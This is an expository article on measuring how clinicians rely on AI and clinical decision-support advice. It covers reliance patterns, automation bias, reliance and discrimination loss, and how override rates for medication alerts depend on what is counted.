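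Pattern 000 causes much of the difference. In these 70 cases, the clinician was wrong, the AI gave the same wrong answer, and the clinician kept it. The traditional definition counts all 70 as over-reliance, although the clinician's answer was the same before and after the advice. They make up two-thirds of the 105 cases counted in the 52.5% over-reliance rate. The traditional under-reliance rate looks low because its denominator of 800 includes 625 cases where the clinician was already right and didn't need the advice.

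The gap can be even wider in real data. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the study of dermatologists described earlier, gives the counts for all eight patterns. The AI was wrong in 1,115 cases, and the dermatologists' final answer was also wrong in 625 of them. The traditional over-reliance rate is therefore 56%. But in 543 of those 625 cases, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the advice. Dermatologists were right at first in 569 of the cases where the AI was wrong, and they switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice in only 82 of these (14%).

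Counting pattern 000 can still be useful. The patient receives the wrong diagnosis whether or not the software caused it, so a safety team may want to know how often the clinician and the AI are both wrong. A concurrent study also can't separate pattern 000 from pattern 100.

The advice may also have had an effect that the codes don't show. A clinician with doubts about a wrong answer might have looked again if the AI had not confirmed it. Campagner and colleagues associate pattern 000 with "automation complacency" for this reason. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) take a stricter position in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, an experiment in which lay people diagnosed fictitious patients. They hold that nobody can infer reliance when the initial decision and the advice agree, because the person may have kept their own opinion.

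A comparison group could help settle the question. In the example, clinicians corrected 5 of the 75 errors they initially shared with the AI. If similar clinicians corrected 15 of 75 after a second look without advice, the AI's agreement would probably account for about ten of the uncorrected errors. Without such a group, 000 is best reported as a shared error, separately from cases in which a clinician changed a right answer.

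The term "over-reliance" also has two meanings. In the dominance view, it means switching to the AI's answer, which can be beneficial (011) or detrimental (100). In the traditional view, over-reliance is always an error. Any report of an over-reliance rate therefore needs to include the codes counted and the denominator.

### Measuring bias with log-odds

The group behind the dominance view also calculates two measures of bias. Its measure of automation bias compares how often wrong advice misled a clinician who had been right (100) with how often such a clinician held firm (101). It uses odds, which are the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it didn't. With N as the total number of decisions, the formula is

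automation bias = ln [ (N₁₀₀ / (N − N₁₀₀)) ÷ (N₁₀₁ / (N − N₁₀₁)) ]

In the example, the odds are 35/965 for pattern 100 and 90/910 for pattern 101. Their ratio is 0.37, and its natural logarithm is −1.00.

Self-anchoring bias is the tendency to keep one's own wrong answer when the AI offers the right one. It uses the same formula, with 010 in place of 100 and 011 in place of 101. The odds are 105/895 and 70/930, so the ratio is 1.56 and its logarithm is 0.44.

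Zero is an odd neutral point for measures like these. An automation bias of zero means that clinicians gave up their right answers exactly half the time when the advice was wrong, not that the wrong advice had no effect. Clinicians who gave up 40% of their right answers would still have a negative score, and those in the example score −1.00 although they gave up 28%.

Campagner and colleagues report the same ratios without the logarithm, so the neutral value in their tables is 1. They mistakenly write that the automation bias ratio equals 1 if and only if RSR is 0. The ratio equals 1 when RSR is 50%, and it increases without limit as RSR approaches 0.

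They prefer these ratios to RAIR and RSR partly because the formula includes all N decisions, which they expect to make the estimates more precise. In the example it makes no real difference. The standard approximation puts a 95% margin of about ±0.40 around the −1.00, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small counts of 35 and 90. Using those two counts alone, ln(35/90) is −0.94 with a margin of ±0.39. The other 875 decisions add nothing, because they contain no information about how clinicians respond when wrong advice contradicts a right answer. (Both margins also treat the decisions as independent, although each clinician made 100 of them.)

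### The appropriate reliance score

The same group combines good acceptance and good rejection in a single score:

appropriate reliance = (N₀₁₁ + N₁₀₁ + N₀₀₁ + N₀₀₀↓ + N₁₁₁↑) / N

The arrows refer to changes in the clinician's confidence. When the clinician and the AI were both right throughout, the case counts only if the clinician became more confident after seeing the advice. When both were wrong throughout, it counts only if the clinician became less confident. The reasoning is that advice can influence a clinician without changing the answer, and growing doubt about a shared error is a healthy response.

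In the example, the three patterns without arrows contribute 70 + 90 + 5 = 165 decisions, or 16.5%. The other two patterns contain 690 decisions, so the score could range from 16.5% to 85.5%, depending on how confidence changed. If confidence moved in the approved direction in half of those cases, the score would be 51%.

The score therefore depends heavily on confidence ratings, which are capped. A clinician who gives the top rating before seeing the advice can't raise it afterward, so a right answer that the AI confirms adds nothing to the score.

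The number of disagreements also limits the score. If the clinicians in the example had made the right choice in all 300 disagreements but never changed their confidence, they would have scored only 30.5%, including half a point for the five shared errors they corrected. The same accuracy figures allow anywhere from 50 to 450 disagreements, so perfect choices in these cases would add between 5 and 45 percentage points. A low score may mean that clinicians handled disagreements badly, or that they seldom disagreed with the AI.

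### Results from six diagnostic settings

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) applied these measures to experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. Twelve radiologists read 120 knee MRI scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays, and 21 clinicians classified 20 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Another 274 professionals assessed endoscopy videos in one or more of three settings, with 30 cases in each. Participants always recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In most settings the researchers simulated the AI and set its accuracy at about 80%.

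Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points in the pooled analysis, although the paper's abstract gives 2. The AI contradicted the initial diagnosis in 27% of cases. In those cases, participants switched to its answer 28% of the time, which the researchers call deference, and kept their own 72% of the time, which they call determination. Deference ranged from 13% among the radiologists reading MRI scans to 44% among the orthopaedic specialists.

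The summary table gives pooled log-odds of −1.50 for automation bias and 0.70 for self-anchoring bias, but the text gives −1.83 and 0.56. Both pairs have a similar practical meaning. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right, clinicians kept their answer roughly five times as often as they switched. When the AI was right and the clinician had been wrong, they rejected the correction nearly twice as often as they accepted it.

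Cabitza and colleagues conclude that automation bias was negligible and that clinicians' failure to use good advice was the more serious problem. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Clinicians who switched in a random 28% of disagreements would also show a negative automation bias (about −0.9) and a positive self-anchoring bias (about 0.9), because they seldom switched. The real clinicians did somewhat better on both measures. But their automation bias of −1.50 still means that they gave up a right answer in nearly one in five of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, which is not negligible if the missed diagnosis is a fracture.

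The orthopaedic specialists did best. Their accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points even though the AI was less accurate than they were on average. The odds ratios that Campagner and colleagues report for this experiment correspond to a RAIR and an RSR of roughly 80% each, so these specialists seem to have been good at telling right advice from wrong. However, these figures are based on only 84 decisions, from seven specialists who each read 12 images.

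Pooled appropriate reliance was 0.28. The researchers classify scores from 0.2 to 0.3 as "poor" and recommend corrective measures below 0.2. But the AI contradicted the clinician in only 27% of cases, so perfect choices in those cases would have contributed at most 0.27. To reach "good" (0.4), clinicians would also have needed to change their confidence in the approved direction in many of the cases where they agreed with the AI.

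The score is also hard to reproduce. For the ECG experiment, Cabitza and colleagues report 0.17, which they would class as insufficient, while Campagner and colleagues report 0.52, which would be "very good", even though both papers define the score in the same way. Missing data is a likely explanation, since Campagner and colleagues describe confidence ratings for the other experiments but not for this one. By their figures, clinicians and the AI agreed from start to finish in about 69% of the ECG cases. Counting none of these cases in one paper and half of them in the other would produce a gap of about 0.35, matching the gap between the published scores.

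The word "deference" also needs care because two papers calculate it differently. For the same ECG experiment, Cabitza and colleagues get 0.32 by dividing the number of switches by the number of initial disagreements, while Campagner and colleagues get 0.10 by dividing it by all the advice given. In the invented data, the two methods would give 35% and 10.5%.

Campagner and colleagues also calculate "appropriate influence", which compares the appropriate reliance score with the score expected by chance. It was −0.59 for the MRI experiment, which they interpret as the radiologists using the advice less well than chance. But their chance model assumes that confidence always goes up or down, with equal probability, so a radiologist who agrees with the AI and stays equally confident falls below that baseline without making a mistake.

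### Diagrams of patterns and benefits

The group presents its results in two kinds of diagram. One, the reliance-pattern diagram, shows the initial judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision in order. Each can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible paths, which are the eight codes. With the counts added, the diagram shows where the final errors came from. Of the 215 final errors in the invented data, 105 occurred when clinicians rejected a correction, 70 when they shared an error with the AI, 35 when they followed wrong advice, and 5 when they abandoned a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

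A benefit diagram has one dot for each clinician. The horizontal axis shows accuracy without the AI and the vertical axis shows the change in accuracy with it, so dots above zero represent clinicians who improved. The average for the ten invented clinicians would be at 75% accuracy without the AI and a gain of 3.5 percentage points with it. The diagram can show that some clinicians got worse even though the average improved.

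Benefit diagrams usually slope downwards, with the weakest clinicians gaining most. The slope can appear even if everyone uses the advice equally well, because weaker clinicians have more errors for the AI to correct and fewer right answers to lose. The slope alone therefore doesn't show that weaker clinicians use the advice better. Suppose two clinicians both have a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 72%, and the AI is right in 80% of cases regardless of whether the clinician is. A clinician with an unaided accuracy of 60% would gain about 9 points, while one with an unaided accuracy of 90% would lose about 2.

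### Dermatologists who seldom switched

The dermatologist study shows how easily RAIR and RSR can mislead when read separately. The 223 participants averaged 15.5 years' experience. Each classified 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant on a slider from 0 to 100, then saw a simulated AI's rating and could move the slider again. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

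The counts reported earlier give a RAIR of 10% (139/1,384) and an RSR of 86% (487/569). The RAIR is low because the dermatologists kept a wrong answer in 1,245 cases where the AI had the right one, which is 23% of all their decisions. Their accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have raised it to 79%.

The clinicians may have been reasonable to override the AI. They knew how accurate it was but not how accurate they were themselves, and someone who expects to be right 90% of the time has little reason to defer to an adviser who is right 80% of the time. They also saw no explanation of the AI's rating and had no information about the patient, so they had little to go on when they disagreed with it.

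The high RSR is even weaker evidence that they recognised bad advice. A dermatologist who ignored the AI completely would have an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero. The dermatologists switched in 10% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 14% of those where it was wrong, so there is no sign that they could tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy still rose slightly because the AI was right in far more of the disagreements than it was wrong, so more switches helped than hurt. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how often people follow advice separately from how well they distinguish good advice from bad.

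Participants' trust in the system fits the same picture. Those who trusted it more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, while those with more medical experience had a lower RAIR and a higher RSR. Both results are what one would expect if trust and experience affected how often people switched rather than how well they chose. (The paper states that trust explained 24% of the variation in RAIR, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to about 6%.)

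Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed these data alongside an earlier experiment in which 244 participants without specialist training matched paintings to art periods. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 51% to 44% among the dermatologists and from 51% to 34% among the art participants. By this measure, the dermatologists were much more resistant to bad advice, but they also resisted good advice more, with an average RAIR of 10% compared with 31% in the art experiment. Within the art experiment, participants who remained more accurate when the advice was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right. Liu found weaker associations of this kind among the dermatologists, and recommends reporting performance under right and wrong advice together.

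The scoring may also have affected the dermatologists' figures. The researchers counted slider positions from 41 to 60 as wrong for both benign and malignant lesions. If a dermatologist rated a malignant lesion at 45, saw the AI's rating of 80 and moved to 59, the answer would be counted as wrong and unchanged, despite a weight of advice of 0.4. A dermatologist who moved from 90 to 62 after seeing a wrong rating of 20 would have the same weight of advice but would be counted as keeping a right answer. Such cases can't explain much of the result, however, because the average weight of advice was only about 0.1.

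RAIR and RSR were also measured on different lesions. Before seeing advice, the dermatologists were right on 67% of the lesions where the AI would be right, but only 51% of those where it would be wrong. The researchers had chosen the AI's errors at random, and the errors seem by chance to have fallen on harder images. Dermatologists may have been less sure of their right answers on these images and so more willing to abandon them, which would lower RSR even if they treated the advice the same way throughout.

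## Separating how often clinicians follow the AI from how well they choose

A clinician can follow an AI too often, too seldom, or in the wrong cases. The usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance mix these faults together, which leads to a contradiction that Guo, Wu and colleagues describe at the start of *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. If people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. But researchers who break down the errors in such studies often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too much.

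The invented data set has the same problem. The clinicians finished at 78.5% and the AI alone would have scored 80%, so they seem to under-rely. Yet their traditional over-reliance rate is 52.5% and their under-reliance rate only 13.75%. In 105 of the 215 final errors, the clinician ended up with the AI's wrong answer. The AI alone would have made those 105 errors too, so the clinicians scored lower only because they rejected the AI's answer 110 times when it was right and 95 times when it was wrong.

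The usual definitions also judge each decision by how it turned out. Suppose that, for a certain kind of scan, the AI is right 90% of the time and the clinician 60%. Following the AI is sensible every time, but one time in ten it will count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues add that a right-or-wrong score counts a mistake the same whether the AI and the clinician were about equally likely to be right or one was far more likely to be.

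### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Their framework imagines a decision-maker who has two recommendations, the clinician's initial judgement and the AI's advice, and must choose one. If the two agree, there is nothing to choose. The reliance level is therefore the probability of choosing the AI's answer when they differ:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ initial judgement)

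For yes-or-no decisions, this is the switch fraction, which is 35% in the example. The framework compares the clinicians with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each source is right in each kind of case. This comparison shows whether 35% is too low and how much it worsens their decisions.

If the rational decision-maker must follow the same source in every case, she picks the one that is more accurate overall, and her score is the rational baseline, R₀. If she can choose the source more likely to be right in each case, her score is the rational benchmark, R. The rate at which she then chooses the AI is the appropriate reliance level. People who choose the AI more often than this over-rely on it, and people who choose it less often under-rely.

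Finally, she may have to follow the AI exactly as often as the real clinicians did. She ranks the disagreements by how much likelier the AI is to be right than the clinician, and accepts the AI's answer from the top of the list until she reaches their rate. Call this score Rᵐ and the clinicians' observed score B. Then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

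Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI at the wrong rate, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases, given that rate. Both are divided by the most that combining the clinician's and the AI's judgments could improve on the better of the two alone.

### Two hospitals with the same switch fraction

The easiest benchmark to calculate assumes that the decision-maker always knows, with hindsight, which source is right. It is stricter than the benchmark Guo and colleagues define, which uses only the information in the available signals.

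With hindsight, she makes the right choice in all 300 disagreements. Adding the 625 cases where both sources were right makes 925 correct decisions out of 1,000, or 92.5%. She can't correct the 75 shared errors, because neither source gives the right answer.

At a reliance level of 35%, the best possible score is 85.5%, which clinicians would reach if all 105 of their switches were to right answers. The reliance loss is therefore 92.5 − 85.5 = 7 percentage points, and the discrimination loss is 85.5 − 78.5 = 7 points. Each loss is 56% of the possible gain over the baseline, which is 12.5 points. The two losses add up to more than the possible gain because the clinicians scored below the baseline.

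The original data set comes from Hospital A. A second invented hospital, Hospital B, uses the same AI on 1,000 cases of its own.

| Code | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 620 | 620 |
| 110 | 5 | 5 |
| 101 | 90 | 120 |
| 100 | 35 | 5 |
| 011 | 70 | 100 |
| 010 | 105 | 75 |
| 001 | 5 | 5 |
| 000 | 70 | 70 |
| Switch fraction | 35% | 35% |
| Overrides, as a share of all decisions | 20.5% | 20.5% |
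| Final accuracy | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Reliance loss | 7 points | 7 points |
| Discrimination loss | 7 points | 1 point |

Clinicians at each hospital switched 105 times and overrode the AI 205 times, so the hospitals look the same on those counts. But 35 of the switches at Hospital A were to wrong answers, compared with five at Hospital B. With the number of switches fixed, each switch to a wrong answer means two fewer correct decisions, because the clinician gives up a right answer and misses a correction she could have accepted instead. Hospital A's 35 wrong switches therefore meant 70 fewer correct decisions, or 7 points.

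RAIR (40% at Hospital A, 57% at Hospital B) and RSR (72% and 96%) also distinguish the hospitals, but they don't show how much accuracy is lost to each fault. With hindsight, the appropriate reliance level is 175/300, or 58%, so clinicians at both hospitals follow the AI too rarely. At Hospital B, this under-reliance accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy, and evidence of the AI's accuracy might be enough to correct it. Clinicians at Hospital A also need help to recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for the two losses, but acknowledge that in practice trying to reduce one will probably affect the other.

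### When a small discrimination loss means little

A clinician who always switches to the AI's answer, or never does, has no discrimination loss, because at reliance levels of 100% and 0% there are no cases left to choose. The loss is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the loss from random switching. If clinicians switched in a random 35% of the 300 disagreements, their accuracy would be 76.75% and their discrimination loss 8.75 points. Hospital A's loss of 7 points is only a fifth smaller than that, while Hospital B's loss of 1 point is almost 90% smaller.

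The split also depends on whether the researcher pools the clinicians. Guo and colleagues calculate Rᵐ separately for each participant, at that participant's own reliance level. Suppose five of Hospital A's ten clinicians never switch and the other five switch in 70% of disagreements, with the same mix of cases and the same eight totals. The best possible scores are then 75% for the first five and 89% for the others, an average of 82%. The reliance loss rises to 10.5 points and the discrimination loss falls to 3.5, because the pooled calculation had treated extreme differences in how often clinicians switch as poor choices of cases.

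### What the clinicians could have known

No real clinician has hindsight, so part of the hindsight loss is unavoidable. Suppose the AI labels its advice as high or low confidence. Among the 300 disagreements, the AI is right in 120 of 150 high-confidence cases and 55 of 150 low-confidence cases. The ideal decision-maker follows only the high-confidence advice and scores 84%. If she knows only that the two answers differ, she should always follow the AI, which scores 80%, the same as the baseline.

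| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Benchmark | Best at 35% reliance | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss at A (points) | Discrimination loss at B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 92.5% | 85.5% | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| The AI's confidence label | 84% | 81.3% | 2.7 | 2.8 | −3.2 |
| Only that the answers differ | 80% | 76.75% | 3.25 | −1.75 | −7.75 |

Hospital A's total shortfall is 14 points against hindsight but 5.5 points against a decision-maker who can see the confidence label. Where the losses are negative, the clinicians did better than anyone could have with that information alone, so they must have used something else, such as the scan itself.

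Researchers face this problem whenever they estimate the benchmark from real data. Each scan or page of notes is unique, so they can't calculate how often the AI is right "in cases like this one" until they decide which cases are alike. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they treat every distinct case as its own category, which comes close to hindsight. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and check on held-out data that the groups are not too fine. Coarse groups can make the benchmark too low, and clinicians who notice more than the groups capture may appear to have no discrimination loss.

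### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, all with lay participants recruited online. Their main results use the upper bound, so some of the discrimination loss they report is uncertainty that nobody could have resolved. In an appendix, they repeated the analysis with grouped cases and say the conclusions held.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was so much better at this that the benchmark was barely higher than the AI's own score, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. They also compared participants who saw a heatmap explanation with those who saw the AI's stated accuracy. The two groups had similar reliance loss, but those who saw the accuracy figure had a smaller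 discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people tell which source was better on each review, but this is hard to explain because the figure was the same for every review.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave participants multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and an AI of roughly their own ability. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they led people to over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, because they accepted the AI's answer on the wrong questions. This suggests that explanations showing when the AI is likely to fail would help more than warnings to trust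 it less.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own before seeing it. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. According to the reanalysis, participants who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is the least certain of the findings, because the appendix reports the difference in reliance loss in the opposite direction.

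### Whether people choose well

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examined the same two faults in ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions. Four of the data sets were medical, with dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer and endoscopists looking for lesions in colonoscopies. Across all ten, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

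To summarise such pairs of figures, the researchers use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes. If H is the rate of switching to right advice, F the rate of switching to wrong advice, and *z* converts a rate to its position on the normal curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(H) − *z*(F)

*c* = −[*z*(H) + *z*(F)] / 2

A *d*′ of zero means people can't tell right advice from wrong, and a positive *c* means they tend to reject advice. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a *d*′ of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6. *d*′ is 0.33 at Hospital A and 1.93 at Hospital B. For the dermatologists described earlier, who switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong, it is about −0.2.

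However, *c* and the reliance level measure different things. Both hospitals have a switch fraction of 35%, but *c* is 0.42 at Hospital A and 0.79 at Hospital B. Hospital B's clinicians are better at recognising good advice and would have switched more often than Hospital A's if they had been equally willing to accept it, so they must have been applying a stricter standard.

Which fault matters more depends on how accurate people and the AI are on their own. In the hotel-review data, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so following the AI more often would have helped a great deal. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people scored 88% and the AI 84%. Berger and colleagues compare AI advice with an alternative in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. For the book reviews, they find that only a large improvement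 in discrimination would have made people with AI advice as accurate as this alternative. The alternative was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten data sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it used a second person in roughly a third of cases.

People may follow the AI more often without getting better at choosing when to follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and more than two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often participants followed it, but had no detectable effect on how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice. Following the AI more often can still raise accuracy. Hospital A's clinicians, for example, would gain 1.5 points if they followed it every time.

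### Radiologists who moved towards the AI without improving

The most detailed evidence from practising clinicians comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

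The researchers estimated a benchmark by fitting a statistical model to the radiologists' unaided probabilities and the AI's. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a source gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best combination of the radiologists' and AI's probabilities scored 0.88, so working together offered a small gain over the AI alone.

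The radiologists' probabilities were 18% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see those predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy rose when the AI's prediction was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the prediction was uncertain. Extra information should never make a rational decision-maker worse on average, because she can ignore whatever is useless.

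Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model in which

log-odds after advice = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × own log-odds

An ideal decision-maker would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but they also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

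This can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist puts the probability at 40%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate, it looks like new evidence for the condition. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would raise her probability from 40% to about 50%, even though the AI's estimate was lower than hers. A single reliance level would not reveal this mistake, and telling her to trust the AI more could make it worse.

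### Choosing the payoff

All of the losses for the two hospitals give a missed disease and a false alarm the same weight, although in medicine the two are seldom equally bad. Agarwal and colleagues give each error its own cost, so a radiologist should recommend follow-up whenever the odds of disease exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. If a miss is four times as costly, the threshold is a 20% chance of disease. A radiologist who thinks the chance is 30% is then right to override an AI that calls the scan clear, even though seven out of ten such patients will be healthy. An analysis based on accuracy would count most of these overrides as poor choices.

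The scoring rule can also by itself make one answer format look better than another. In the rearrest experiment, Guo and colleagues conclude that people did better when they gave probabilities than when they answered yes or no. They scored both kinds of answer as 1 minus the squared error. Under that rule, someone who answers "50%" every time scores 0.75, while someone who answers yes or no and is right 67% of the time scores 0.67. At least part of the apparent advantage of probabilities therefore comes from the rule.

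When there is no agreed payoff, researchers can test whether a conclusion holds under many different payoffs. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for comparisons of AI models by checking their ranking across a family of scoring rules.

### Information that the data lack

The same follow-up study tests whether clinicians have information that an AI lacks. The researchers trained five AI models on chest X-rays to predict the results of blood tests for heart problems. They then measured how much a prediction improved when it also used the radiologists' written reports. For all five models, the model and the reports together provided more information than either did alone.

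Emergency doctors may have a similar advantage. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) examines whether their decisions to admit or discharge patients with gastrointestinal bleeding reflect anything beyond the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) reports suggestive evidence that they do. A doctor who sends home fewer patients than the score recommends may therefore be responding to something she saw at the bedside. A benchmark that uses only the recorded data may count her good judgement as a reliance loss.

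Clinicians sometimes use less of what they know once they see the AI's advice. In Agarwal's experiment, clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities about 4% closer to the reference standard, and the AI did not significantly change that benefit on average. But *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on radiologists reading chest X-rays, reports that they engaged less with the history when the AI's prediction was shown. Some reduction is rational, because a good prediction leaves less for the history to add. But the reduction was about 2.6 times as large as that would justify, and the radiologists with the AI moved furthest from the benchmark in the cases where the history should have helped most.

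## What an override rate counts, and out of what total

Hospitals seldom record the clinicians' initial judgements and the right answers needed to calculate reliance loss and discrimination loss. Instead, they usually report an override rate, which is the number of overrides divided by some total. This rate depends heavily on which total they choose and which actions they count as overrides.

### One set of decisions, several rates

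In the invented data set, clinicians overrode the AI in 205 of 1,000 decisions, or 20.5%. But 195 of these overrides came from the 300 cases where clinicians initially disagreed with the AI, so the override rate in those cases was 65%.

Suppose the AI produced advice on 100 more cases and nobody opened it. The hospital could count these cases as overrides, count them only in the total, or leave them out.

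| What the hospital counts | Calculation | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides out of all advice that clinicians saw | 205/1,000 | 20.5% |
| Overrides out of initial disagreements | 195/300 | 65% |
| Unopened advice as overrides | 305/1,100 | 27.7% |
| Unopened advice in the total only | 205/1,100 | 18.6% |

The same gap appears in real data. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases and rejected its diagnosis in 104 of them (20.8%). In another 33 cases, they abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI had also given. That makes at least 137 overrides in 1,300 diagnoses, or 10.5%.

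The choice of total matters most when researchers compare different kinds of software. Some systems give advice on every case, but a safety alert usually appears only when the clinician has done something that conflicts with the software's rules, so almost every alert is an initial disagreement. If the AI in the invented example gave advice only when it disagreed with the clinician, the same clinicians would have an override rate of 65% instead of 20.5%.

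Researchers also have to decide whether to count alerts, orders or patients. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (92%). The physicians had placed 92,272 orders, so they overrode about seven alerts per 100 orders. The choice also matters when alerts repeat. If a warning appears three times during one visit and the doctor acts on the third, the override rate is 67% per alert and zero per patient.

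### Actions that a log can confuse

Overriding advice is only one of several ways in which clinicians can fail to follow it.

| Action | What the clinician does | What an electronic record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Makes a decision that differs from the advice | The advice and the decision, but not the thinking behind it |
| Dismissal | Closes the message without considering it | The click, and perhaps how long the message was open |
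| Non-use | Never opens the advice | Whether the advice appeared on the screen, if the software logs this |
| Delay | Puts the decision off | A "remind me later" click and any later order |
| Partial acceptance | Follows part of the advice, such as the drug but not the dose | The difference, if the record keeps the details of both |
| Later reversal | Accepts the advice and then undoes the decision | A cancelled order, if someone checks later records |

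A considered override and a dismissal often end in the same click, so a log may not distinguish them. A log that compares only the final figure with the advice would also miss partial acceptance, recording an override when a GP moves their estimate halfway towards the AI's.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these distinctions matter. It examines a rule-based, non-AI alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert appeared as doctors opened a patient's chart and offered ready-made orders for a drug, a blood test and a specialist's opinion. Of the 1,243 times it appeared, doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and clicked "remind me next visit" 182 times (14.6%).

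Doctors who did not override the alert did not always follow its advice, because accepting it only placed the orders in a basket, and the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors placed the blood test order in the basket in 28.2% of cases and signed 32.5% of those orders, so the alert led directly to a signed order for the test only about 9% of the time. They signed none of the requests for a specialist's opinion. Four of the signed drug orders seem to have been mistakes, which were discovered when patients told their doctors.

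The 742 overrides also include many delays. In 650 of them, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If these are counted as delays instead of overrides, the override rate falls from 59.6% to 7.4%. Some doctors also acted on the advice without using the alert's buttons. Doctors who saw the alert placed orders in line with its recommendations more often than the comparison group (49.9% against 34.6%), but they signed few orders from within the alert.

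### High override rates for medication alerts

Most research on override rates concerns software that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, allergies and wrong doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 such studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. A 2006 review had found nearly the same range, 49% to 96%, according to *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*.

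The type of alert explains little of this spread. The rates ran from 56.3% to 95.6% for drug interactions, from 46% to 95% for allergies and from 74.4% to 97.1% for warnings about kidney function. Dose alerts had consistently high rates, between 82% and 96.8%.

Low specificity, the tendency to flag safe prescriptions, is a major cause of high override rates. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags all of these and 5% of the 9,900 safe ones. It produces 595 alerts, 495 of them false. A perfect prescriber, who accepts every true alert and overrides every false one, would override 83% of them. If the software flagged only 1% of the safe prescriptions, the same prescriber would override 99 of 199 alerts, or 50%.

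*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Clinicians overrode 95% of alerts across inpatients and outpatients.

Even warnings that a hospital has selected as the most serious can be mostly false. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, examined 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions at a Belgian teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Half of the alerts were for a combination of two blood-thinning drugs. The software searched for both drugs within seven days before or after a new prescription, so it also alerted when a doctor replaced one with the other. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of the overrides for this combination and found that the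 patient had prescriptions for both drugs at once in only 88 (1.1%).

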